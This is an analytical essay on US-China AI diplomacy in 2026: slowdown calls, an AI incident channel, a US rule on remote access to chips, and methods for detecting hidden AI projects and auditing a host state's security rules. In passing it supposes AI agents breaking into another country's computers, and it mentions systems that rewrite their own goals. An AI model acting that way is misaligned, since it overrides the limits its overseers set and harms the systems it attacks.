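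One of the experts, Ma Jihua, predicted that no company would slow down, because each wanted the others to do so while it kept going. Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, have since said that their companies slowed internal development, and Altman said that this was a real competitive disadvantage, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. These statements are only moderate evidence against Ma's prediction, because outsiders can't tell how fast the companies would otherwise have gone.

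Amodei also displeased his own government. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* reports that President Trump called the efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Trump's reaction suggests that Amodei's essay was not part of an American plan to contain China.

In the same week, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay of his own. He accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere, and warned that American models could quickly find many weaknesses in China's critical infrastructure. Amodei considers a Chinese lead dangerous and Chen considers the existing American lead dangerous, and both could be right, as in Jervis's security dilemma.

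### Who should go first

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, rejected the idea of an agreement. He said on Fox News that China had already refused to slow down and that, unlike with the Soviet Union during the Cold War, it would be impossible to check whether China kept a promise. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

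Whether compliance can be verified is partly a technical question, which the reported remarks do not discuss. If Sacks is right, China also has a reason not to sign, because it would be no better able to catch an American laboratory that broke the rules. His claim also leaves China little it can do to improve its position, since admitting inspectors is unlikely to satisfy an official who has already decided that inspections would prove nothing.

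Yuyuantantian, the Chinese state-linked account that had criticized the H20, wrote that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules were equally effective for its own companies. This is a reasonable demand on a country that wants to restrict others, and it is easier to check than whether a hidden laboratory exists. It is also convenient for China, which would not have to do anything until the United States had finished. In 1946, Baruch and Gromyko also deadlocked over which side had to act first.

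### The September dialogue

By then, the two governments had already held their first AI dialogue, in September, during the eighth round of their trade consultations and a few days before Xi visited Washington. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. China's Commerce Ministry said follow-up would continue under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

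The governments made it hard to separate safety from commerce by placing the dialogue there. The chairmen were Vice-Premier He Lifeng for China and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent for the United States. Two months later, Bessent's department wrote the rule that restricted China's access to chips, so from Beijing's perspective, the official asking for cooperation on safety was also withholding hardware.

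CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the United States and China announced a channel for AI-related incidents on September 26, at the end of Xi's visit. The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", a term that now appears in American documents about ordinary AI chips. The next exchange was due by November.

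Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that to set up an incident channel, each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on how bad an incident must be before one tells the other. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent, a program that acts on its own, breaking into computers in the other country. He also thinks the channel will last only if it protects sensitive information. A rival could learn from an honest report of such a break-in what the agent was able to do and which defenses it got through.

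In July, former US officials argued that AI safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). They may have said so to win over skeptics at home, since Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies had told the Los Angeles Times in May that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks. But the argument appeared in the South China Morning Post, where Chinese officials could read it too.

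Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two days later, an editorial in the state-run China Daily, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), welcomed dialogue but said that the United States was contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China.

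### The chip rule of November 16

The US Commerce Department added another restriction four days later. American law already required a license to ship the most advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries over the internet. The Institute for Progress, an American research group, estimates that such remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Singh relays these figures from Nikkei Asia in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

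The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains the new rule. Anyone who knows that advanced chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, needs a license if that center will give companies based in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is a measure of chip speed. Nvidia's H100 chip scores about 15,800 on this scale, so the limit is

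12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

which agrees with the figure of about 750 in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The European laboratory EFAI, by comparison, expects the equivalent of about 11,400. The chips may not be of the same type, but the rule clearly affects projects much smaller than the training of the world's most advanced models.

The rule is narrower in other respects. It exempts systems that recommend products and posts, and the department will consider license applications case by case. Data centers that already serve the affected companies have 90 days to get a license. China may therefore lose much less than a quarter of its capacity.

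The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk that chips will end up in China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if they meet reporting requirements. The exemption may have a real security reason, because American authorities can inspect and punish an American company more easily than a Malaysian one. The exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors.

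#### Stated and alleged motives

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule will stop companies from getting around existing restrictions. But its release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), also says that the United States wants the world to adopt American technology, and the mission statement at the foot includes "continued U.S. strategic technology leadership". That statement covers everything the bureau does, so it is weak evidence about this rule. Bessent gave better evidence on November 20, when he said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

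American officials say openly that they want to stay ahead and that they regard the lead as part of the country's security, so the wish is not a pretext. China's Commerce Ministry objects to treating the lead as a security matter. Its spokesperson threatened countermeasures and said that Washington had "generalized the concept of national security", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The two governments can agree on what the rule does and why the Americans want it but still disagree about whether keeping a rival behind counts as protection, and inspectors could not settle that disagreement.

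The Chinese Foreign Ministry went further and accused the United States of unreasonably suppressing China's high-tech industries. Bessent's remark supports part of this allegation about intent, because he clearly wants China to stay behind in AI. But the remark does not show that he would want this even if he thought Chinese models were harmless.

Domestic politics may explain the timing. Members of Congress were attacking the department for failing to keep Nvidia's chips out of China. Chen Hong, a Chinese academic quoted in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, thought the rule was hasty and reflected political pressure and power struggles between departments. This reading is more charitable than the ministry's, since it implies that some officials wanted to restrain China while others mainly wanted to stop being blamed.

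### Allied governments

The November rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which had angered American allies. The Biden administration had published that rule in January 2025, a week before leaving office. It exempted 18 close partners from most limits on advanced chips and capped sales to most other countries. It also controlled exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. The 18 partners included only 10 of the European Union's 27 members, so Poland could not buy chips as freely as Germany.

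Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected on the day the rule came out, saying that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, partly because it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The US government thus accepted the complaint about unequal treatment without the Europeans having to show that anyone had meant to hold Poland back.

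The June 2026 order under which allied governments lost access to two Anthropic models applied to all foreigners, so it was probably not meant to disadvantage allies in particular. An allied ministry that relied on the models probably cared more about losing them overnight than about the motive.

### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the chip rule was due to take effect. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes a warm meeting with no major breakthrough. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thought Beijing blamed the new restrictions on divisions within the American government and so wanted to stay close to Trump. The officials beside Trump included Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose agencies had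 helped draft the restrictions.

The next day Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the meeting contains this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) notes that Xinhua reported only that Xi had told Trump the countries should work together to keep AI under human control. The two statements are compatible, but Xi's could mean much less. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Roosevelt and Churchill were allies, yet their unwritten promise to share everything caused trouble within months.

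The AI dialogue has produced no public result since then. The Taiwanese outlet UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next round would take place on November 27. On December 3 The Free Press Journal, relaying the South China Morning Post, reported that the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear. Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen.

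The same report covers a forum in Hong Kong where senior Chinese AI advisers rejected a general slowdown. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI. His answer supports Sacks's claim that China does not want to slow down. It fits less well with the American fear that China would use an agreed pause to catch up, since a government with that plan would probably welcome Amodei's proposal. Gao did accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Another adviser, Gong Ke, wanted China and the United States to start using the incident channel. They would first have to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents to report.

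## Detecting a hidden national project

American officials who wonder about a secret AGI program in China's mountains want to know whether it exists. In the invented case, State B also wants to know whether any hidden laboratory in State A uses the shared program's weights, methods or staff. If the members have banned advanced AI development outside the program, as in the joint project that *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) mentions, A's laboratory is a violation either way. Without such a ban, it matters much more whether the laboratory uses the program's weights, methods or staff.

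### Why misuse is harder to prove than existence

A hidden project that trains advanced models needs thousands of chips, a building to hold them, and a lot of electricity and cooling, any of which outsiders may notice. Copied weights and knowledge of methods are much harder to notice. B could therefore find A's laboratory and still not know where its models came from, since A's engineers might have discovered the same methods themselves. Comparing the two sets of weights directly would help, but A would have to agree to it, and further training would have changed the copied weights.

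A team that takes a finished model from the shared program can skip most of the training, which also makes its laboratory harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including a draft treaty that addresses this by setting a lower limit on further training. The treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and further training of an existing model above 10²³, a tenth as much.

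The best place to look for stolen weights may be where data leave the shared program. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a device on every data cable between a data center and the outside world. Each device would record hashes (short codes that change if the data change) of everything that passes through the cable. An auditor could later demand the data behind any hash and have a secure facility check them. If weights had gone out over a cable, A would have to produce them or explain why it couldn't. The method covers only the cables, so it would not detect information that an engineer had memorized.

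There is less evidence on methods and staff. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research, several of them aimed at covert projects, and ranks them informally by weighing their effectiveness against drawbacks such as lost privacy. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six include satellites and only two would monitor where researchers work. Job records could still help B. If 40 of the 60 engineers whom A sent to the program later took jobs that A refused to describe, B would have reason to ask more questions, although all 40 might be working on missile guidance rather than a hidden AI project.

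### What a hidden project leaves behind

#### Chip records

Few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all of them, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the most advanced machines for printing them. Inspectors could therefore follow each new chip from the factory to a data center.

Chips that have already left the factory are a bigger problem. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China and the remaining 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect more tracing to reduce the number of unaccounted-for chips to about a million, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

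A million is a very high bound. The largest AI data center that Epoch AI lists, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.475 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. B may also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch's catalog of data centers, which covers only large sites, accounts for about 15% of the chips.

#### Satellite images

According to its methodology, Epoch AI finds and measures those sites by combining satellite images with building permits and company statements. A state with a secret laboratory would be unlikely to publish the permits, so the images would matter more. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends such images as an independent check on what developers disclose.

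Koopmanschap and Barten report a test by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognize data centers in satellite images. It found every site in his sample that used more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need, and missed all four smaller ones. The main clue is large cooling towers on a small building. A 10-megawatt site needs such towers, but its building may cover only 2,000 square meters. Just 3% of American commercial buildings up to nine times that size have a cooling tower. Smaller data centers can use the same cooling equipment as a hotel or a supermarket.

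The European laboratory EFAI expects to have the equivalent of about 11,400 chips, so a hidden project with the same resources would be close to the limit of what Clymer's program could find. That limit is based on one small test. Intelligence agencies may do better, but they may also do worse because nobody had tried to hide the buildings in the sample.

#### Electricity and money

AI data centers draw power steadily, day and night, so they stand out in a utility's records. Smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. If A's utilities shared their records, B could identify buildings with a steady load of 10 megawatts, but it could not determine from the load what was inside them.

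Large projects also leave financial traces. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that secretly developing a model the size of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model would cost about $441 million under the restrictions in one draft treaty. Auditors could look for payments split up to avoid notice, as banks do to detect money laundering. The paper concludes that no single tool would defeat a determined state but that a combination could expose one.

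### Six layers of verification

Verification is the means by which one state checks that another is doing what it has declared or promised. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper without formal peer review, describe six largely independent ways to do it for AI. They cover only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. A state would confidentially declare its large collections of chips and what it did with them, and the other parties would then check four things:

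- The declared work is what the state claims it is.
- The declared work obeys the rules.
- The declared data centers do no undeclared work.
- The state has no undeclared data centers or large scattered collections of chips.

A cheating state will choose the violation it is least likely to get caught committing. If the other parties would detect three kinds of violation 90% of the time and an undeclared data center 40% of the time, the system is only about 40% reliable. A could also run its hidden project inside a declared data center, perhaps even the shared program's, since A is the host.

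Each of the six layers includes some way to make all four checks:

| Layer | How it works | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips keep signed records of their own work | Limited versions exist | Attackers have repeatedly broken such features |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data that chips exchange | Needs research; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Encryption can make the samples useless |
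| Analog sensors | Meters track power use, and trusted computers rerun parts of the declared work | Needs research and new equipment | Measurements are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations in confidence | Ready to set up | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Simple, with many precedents | Some people lie well |
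| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, intercepted messages and hacking | Already in use | Other states can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and inspections of suspect sites only as supplements, because a state could get around them. They have more confidence in records of where each chip has been since it left the factory.

#### What the experts contributed

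Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 specialists in computer security, hardware, machine learning, policy and international relations. The specialists were asked to point out mistakes or answer narrow technical questions, so the interviews don't show how many of them think verification would work. Some answers were discouraging. A hardware expert recalled that security researchers had broken a certain kind of protective module every time they got hold of one. Several security experts said they don't normally plan for a government, its chipmakers and its cloud companies all working together to deceive an inspector. The interviewees are anonymous, so readers can't judge how much weight each opinion deserves.

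#### Time and cost

The three layers that rely on people could start soonest, since they need no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also expects human sources to be usable in less than a year. Baker and colleagues say the three technical layers depend on progress in research, followed by pilot projects, attempts by outsiders to break the equipment, and manufacturing.

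If the security features in today's chips could not be fixed, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. External devices would avoid that expense, but precise measurements might require one per chip, or millions in all. By comparison, the paper mentions only $4.1 million in research grants in 2024, with another $2–10 million expected the following year.

Others are more optimistic. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from a research group at Oxford, says a serious effort could make it possible to verify AI work in data centers within a few years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) expects the technology to take one or two years. Its author is not neutral, since he contributed to the plan and has recommended grants to organizations building the equipment. In their summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on that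 plan, Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost several billion dollars, or perhaps 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data center. This estimate is far below $120 billion, mainly because it assumes nobody would have to replace the chips.

#### How many people must keep the secret

Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in developers' papers. OpenAI listed 287 for GPT-4, Meta 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out many of the people who build and maintain data centers.

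Suppose that each person in a secret project has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. With 287 people, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99²⁸⁷ ≈ 94%

If each person on a hidden project has an independent 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one of 30 people does so is only 26%. The 1% is an invented figure, and loyalty and fear could make the real one much lower. A could choose a small number of people it trusted, and small teams will become more practical as AI does more of the engineering.

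*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make human sources more important by flooding the world with disinformation and noise.

#### Compute accounting

All of this depends on what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting, in which inspectors add up the work a state's chips could have done and compare it with the work the state declared. They count chips rather than electricity or algorithms because electricity has too many other uses and an algorithm takes up almost no space.

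A data center with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the declared work explains 6.1 million and the power meters indicate that the chips were busy all month, 1.1 million chip-hours are unaccounted for, equivalent to about 1,500 chips running all month. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes checking random samples from records that the operator has already committed to, which would take much less work than checking everything.

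Imprecise measurements matter more at large sites. A 5% error in a data center with a million chips is 50,000 chips, five times the number in the smallest building that Clymer's program could reliably find. B may therefore learn more from better meters at A's declared sites than from more satellite images of A's mountains.

### Estimates of what would escape

Clymer's test provides little evidence about a state that is trying to hide. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, tried to estimate that case as part of Plan A, a July 2026 scenario in which the United States and China regulate AI jointly. A reader of the follow-up post *additional research for plan a* quotes the result. If China began diverting chips a year before the agreement and both governments acted competently, China could keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States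 unambiguous evidence. The group gives this range an 80% probability. It would be about 20,000 to 280,000 of the 20.2 million chips that Epoch counted.

This is an estimate of how much compute could escape clear proof, not of the chance of discovering it. The forecasters say they disagreed among themselves and remain very uncertain. Even their upper figure is much more optimistic than the million chips Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out, partly because the forecasters assume investigators could trace nearly all chips through customer records.

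In its scenario, the AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10% chance that a covert project would both stay hidden and advance fast enough to win, and it concludes that cheating would not be worthwhile. One reader objected that China might sign and cheat anyway, because the agreement would slow the United States even if the covert project never won. A's laboratory could likewise be useful without ever overtaking the program, either as insurance or as a way to exploit the shared results.

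### An alarm that is right half the time

Suppose B has four independent sources of evidence about A, perhaps chip records, satellite images, a whistleblower program and its own spies. Each has a 30% chance of detecting a hidden project if there is one. The chance that all four miss it is 0.7⁴, or 24%, so the chance that at least one detects it is 76%.

Each source also has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm when A has no such project. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. If B starts with a 20% belief that A has a hidden project, Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is right:

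(0.20 × 0.76) / (0.20 × 0.76 + 0.80 × 0.185) ≈ 51%

Although the system catches three quarters of hidden projects, about half of its alarms are wrong, because honest hosts are four times as common as cheating ones in this example. The number of sources that raise an alarm matters a great deal:

| Sources raising an alarm | Chance if A has a hidden project | Chance if A has none | B's belief afterward |
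|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 81% | 7% |
| One | 41% | 17% | 38% |
| Two or more | 35% | 1.4% | 86% |

If B acted only when two sources agreed, it would rarely accuse an honest host but would miss about two thirds of cheating hosts.

These figures assume that the sources are independent. If the satellite analysts looked at a building because a spy had told them to, and the whistleblower was the spy's informant, B would have one source instead of three. The 5% also applies to the search of A's territory as a whole. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate of about 500 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide. If B's analysts examined all of them and misjudged just 1%, they would produce five false alarms.

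Repeating the search also raises the risk of a false alarm. If B checks once a year and each year's errors are independent, an honest A has a 64% chance of setting off at least one false alarm within five years. A would be wise to agree with B in advance on what happens after an alarm.

#### Acting on an alarm

In the earlier example, B should leave the program once its suspicion passes 30%. A single alarm raises it to 38%, so B would leave even though A was probably honest. A simple follow-up check would be better than leaving or ignoring the alarm. Suppose B asks to visit the suspicious building, and the visit has an 80% chance of exposing a real project and a 5% chance of a false alarm. A positive finding would raise B's suspicion from 38% to about 91%, and a negative one would lower it to about 11%.

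Baker and colleagues suggest a similar sequence for ambiguous findings. The other parties could ask for an explanation, investigate one site, demand more intrusive checks there, ask for a temporary shutdown of the chips, and finally impose partial penalties. B might have to make the first request privately, since a mistaken public accusation could start the spiral of suspicion that both sides want to avoid.

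Even a correct alarm may show only that a laboratory exists. B might be 91% sure of that and have no idea whether anyone there had used the shared weights. B could reasonably demand that A declare the laboratory, but it would need other evidence to accuse A of theft.

### Falling compute needs and know-how

Hidden data centers will become harder to find as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power. If the compute needed for a particular ability halved every year, a laboratory that needs 100,000 chips today would need 10,000 in a little over three years, which is the limit of Clymer's test. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the rest of an agreement does, because inspectors can still monitor the chips they know about. Inspectors already cannot rule out a concealed site with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

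This problem is less severe for a laboratory that wants to keep up with the shared program. If the program also uses better methods and keeps adding chips, its rival will still need a large facility. But a laboratory that only wants to reproduce a dangerous ability from three years ago will need a smaller facility every year. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that verification could permanently prevent any fixed ability from spreading. They would use it to watch the newest abilities and gain time to prepare defenses. Astral Codex Ten similarly argues that Plan A would stop working once a university's computers were enough to train a dangerous model.

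Better sensors will not solve the problem of know-how. An engineer who goes home after two years in the program will use what she learned, and if an interviewer asks about it, she may truthfully answer that every engineer relies on experience. Interviewers would need a list of the methods that members had promised not to take home, and they would have to explain a method to ask about it. Even then, they would struggle to prove that she hadn't found the method in a published paper.

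### Is verification impossible?

David Sacks's claim that the United States cannot verify an AI agreement with China is too broad. A project that used hundreds of thousands of chips would leave sales records, need as much power as a town, and probably employ hundreds of people. A state could hide some of this, but to keep the project secret it would have to hide all of it from everyone for years. His claim is much closer to the truth for a project with a few thousand chips, and it would be right for most transfers of know-how.

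Baker and colleagues concede that the technical equipment isn't ready, and he could also raise this as an objection. But chip tracing and the layers that rely on people don't have to wait for it.

A more serious objection is that verification can become harder as it improves. War on the Rocks argues that each additional assurance may expose valuable secrets, but limiting that exposure leaves doubts that domestic opponents can use to demand more assurance. Better AI analysis helps inspectors find violations but also lets them infer more from whatever else they see. This tradeoff could defeat an agreement that required near certainty.

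B can stay in the program without being nearly certain that A has no hidden project. After A imposed two security rules in the earlier example, B's suspicion was 36%, above its limit of 30%. If B's four sources then search and find nothing, its suspicion falls to about 14%. An honest A could therefore keep B in the program, even though the sources would miss a hidden project about a quarter of the time.

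## Auditing whether a security rule is justified

If B searches A for a hidden laboratory and finds none, it still doesn't know whether A's rules are fair. The rules may serve a commercial purpose, as the American restrictions on Britain in 1942 partly did.

B therefore needs an audit, a review of each rule by people other than those who wrote it. No shared AI program has run one. The best precedent comes from trade law, where states have argued since 1947 over who may judge security claims.

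### What A would have to show

For a rule to pass the audit, A would have to:

1. Name the threat in writing.
2. Give evidence that the rule reduces it.
3. Look for a less restrictive rule that protects the program equally well.
4. Apply the rule equally to its own people.
5. Set a date on which the rule expires.
6. Let B appeal to someone who did not write the rule.

A could justify the publication delay by stating that outside companies could copy a new training method within weeks of reading about it. Auditors can check that claim, whereas "protecting the program" is too vague to check. Putting the reason in writing also makes it harder for A to change it later. If A says in January that the delay protects against copying and in June that it protects against misuse, B can ask why the reason changed.

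As evidence, A could show how long outsiders took to reproduce methods the program has already published. If they had usually found the same methods on their own before publication, the delay protects very little. For rules about access, testers could try to steal a dummy file with the rule in force and again without it. The results will seldom be precise, but A should still write down an estimate, such as the fall in the chance of theft from 10% to 5% in the earlier example, so that auditors can ask how A reached it.

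A could soften the delay in several ways. It could hold back training methods but publish test results at once, or let B's universities read everything early under the confidentiality agreement that A's own people sign. It could also cut the delay to three months. If task length doubles every four months, B's readers would then be behind by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, instead of 2.8.

A should list the alternatives it considered and explain why it rejected each one. That list is probably the best evidence about intent that an audit can produce, although officials may have rejected a milder rule only because it meant more work.

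If a security rule lapses after a year, the burden of proof is on A to show that the threat still exists. Without an expiry date, B has to show that an old rule has outlived its purpose, using records that A holds.

The appeal has to be quick, and the members must decide in advance whether the rule stays in force during it. Keeping the rule in force seems better for most rules, because A can still publish a delayed paper but nobody can recall a leaked method. This gives A a reason to drag out the appeal, so the appeal needs a deadline of weeks.

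### A test for unequal refusals

Auditors can use the security office's figures to test whether it applies a rule equally. Suppose that in one year A's staff make 400 requests for restricted files and the office refuses 20 (5%), while B's staff make 100 requests and the office refuses 15 (15%).

The gap could be bad luck. If nationality made no difference, the best estimate of the refusal rate would be 35 out of 500, or 7%. A z-score divides the observed gap by the typical size of the gap that chance would produce:

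z = (0.15 − 0.05) / √(0.07 × 0.93 × (1/400 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.10 / 0.0285 ≈ 3.5

Statisticians usually start to doubt that a gap is due to chance when the score passes 2. At 3.5, chance alone would produce a gap that wide in fewer than one comparison in 500.

B's officials might stop there and complain. But suppose the auditors now sort the requests by how sensitive the files are:

| | A's requests | Refused | B's requests | Refused |
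|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive files | 100 | 20 (20%) | 75 | 15 (20%) |
| Other files | 300 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| All files | 400 | 20 (5%) | 100 | 15 (15%) |

The gap between A's and B's refusal rates disappears when requests for sensitive files are counted separately from the rest. The office refuses one sensitive request in five, whoever makes it, and grants all other requests. B's overall refusal rate is higher only because three quarters of its requests are for sensitive files, compared with one quarter of A's.

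Real figures would rarely be this clear. For example, if only 10 of A's 20 refusals had concerned sensitive files, the office would have refused 10% of A's sensitive requests and 20% of B's. The z-score for that gap is about 1.9, just short of the usual threshold, so the auditors would need another year of data.

The test also depends on honest labels. If A's office decides what is sensitive after seeing who asked, "sensitive" may just mean that the request came from B. The auditors could remove the names and nationalities from a sample of requests and have someone else sort them.

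Some unequal treatment does not appear in the figures. A's engineers may have standing access to sensitive files and not need to ask, and B's engineers may give up asking. If B's engineers dropped 40 of their 75 sensitive requests and the office refused 20% of the remaining 35, B's overall refusal rate would fall from 15% to about 12%, even though its engineers would be seeing less.

A small program may have too few requests for the test to detect unfair treatment. If A's staff made 80 requests and B's made 20, with the same refusal rates of 5% and 15%, the z-score would be only 1.6. Frequent testing, on the other hand, produces false alarms. Auditors who tested six rules every month would run 72 tests a year, and if chance alone crosses the threshold 5% of the time, an entirely fair office would fail three or four of them. A and B should agree on the threshold and the number of tests before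 anyone sees the data.

#### What the figures can say about motive

If a gap remains after the auditors sort requests by sensitivity, job and experience, it is good evidence that the office treats B's people differently, unless the auditors have missed some other difference between the requests. The gap does not show why the office treats them differently, because a clerk who finds B's paperwork unfamiliar, an officer who dislikes foreigners and a minister pursuing a hidden national project could each produce it.

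A gap of zero doesn't clear A if its officials chose the criterion with B in mind. B also can't use the test to judge whether refusing 20% of sensitive requests is reasonable for anybody. B may learn more from how A responds to the figures, because a host that wants only security should be willing to correct a gap that doesn't protect anything.

### Security claims in trade law

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promise to limit tariffs and other trade barriers, but the WTO's main treaty on goods has an exception for security. A member may take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action concerns nuclear materials or military supplies, or occurs in time of war or another "emergency in international relations". It may also withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to those interests.

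The negotiators saw in 1947 that countries could abuse the security exception. The Dutch delegate feared a very big loophole and imagined a country justifying protection for its farmers by pointing out that some peace treaties were still unsigned. The American delegate replied that the exception had to allow real security measures without letting countries introduce commercial ones "under the guise of security".

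#### Russia's transit restrictions

No panel ruled on the exception until 2019. Ukraine had complained that Russia was barring some Ukrainian goods bound for Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan and forcing trucks and trains carrying others to detour through Belarus. Russia replied that these were security measures and that the panel had no power to review them. The panel's report, the WTO's *Russia* (2019), rejects that argument, holding that a state can't use the exception as "an incantation that shields a challenged measure from all scrutiny."

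The panel checked for itself whether there was an emergency. It relied on UN General Assembly resolutions, one of which had recognized an armed conflict, and on other countries' sanctions on Russia.

The panel then applied a test of good faith. A state may decide what its essential security interests are, but it has to describe them well enough to show they are genuine. The further the situation is from war, the more detail it has to give. Russia had only alluded to the security of its border, but the panel found this "minimally satisfactory" because the situation was so close to war.

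For its last test, the panel asked whether the restrictions were so remote from the emergency that nobody could plausibly believe Russia had adopted them to protect its security. It found that they were not, and ruled for Russia.

This test is much easier to pass than the audit of the publication delay. The panel left it to Russia to decide whether the restrictions were necessary, so Russia did not have to consider milder ones. Under a separate article of trade law, milder alternatives do matter when a state defends a restriction on health grounds.

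A measure with mixed motives can pass. Ukraine argued that Russia was punishing it for a trade agreement with the European Union. The panel accepted that the 2016 restrictions were a direct response to that agreement, but considered this only a partial explanation, because Ukraine's turn toward the EU was closely connected to the emergency. In *Separating the political from the economic*, Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen (2021) found obvious economic motives in a preliminary economic analysis, and thought these cast doubt on the plausibility of the restrictions and on Russia's good faith. The American rule of 1942 would also have passed easily, since keeping plant designs at home makes leaks less likely.

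The plausibility test can still catch a rule that has nothing to do with its stated purpose. In 2020 another panel considered Qatar's complaint that Saudi Arabia had failed to protect a Qatari broadcaster from piracy. According to *Saudi Arabia-IP Rights and the security exception* (2020), the panel adopted the Russian framework after noting that both parties and most of the other states involved agreed with it. The panel accepted that keeping the broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers fitted a policy of cutting off contact with Qatar, but it saw no such connection between that policy and Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute the pirates.

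#### American steel tariffs

In 2018 the United States put tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminum, arguing that imports threatened industries it needed for its defense. CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs* recounts that panels ruled against the United States in four disputes. In the dispute with China, the panel concluded that the United States had not imposed the tariffs in time of war or another emergency in international relations (WTO, 2022).

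The panel reached that conclusion without having to decide what American officials really wanted. Members of a shared program could also avoid judging motives by agreeing on a list of circumstances in which the host may, for example, close a compartment. An auditor would then only have to check whether one of those circumstances had occurred.

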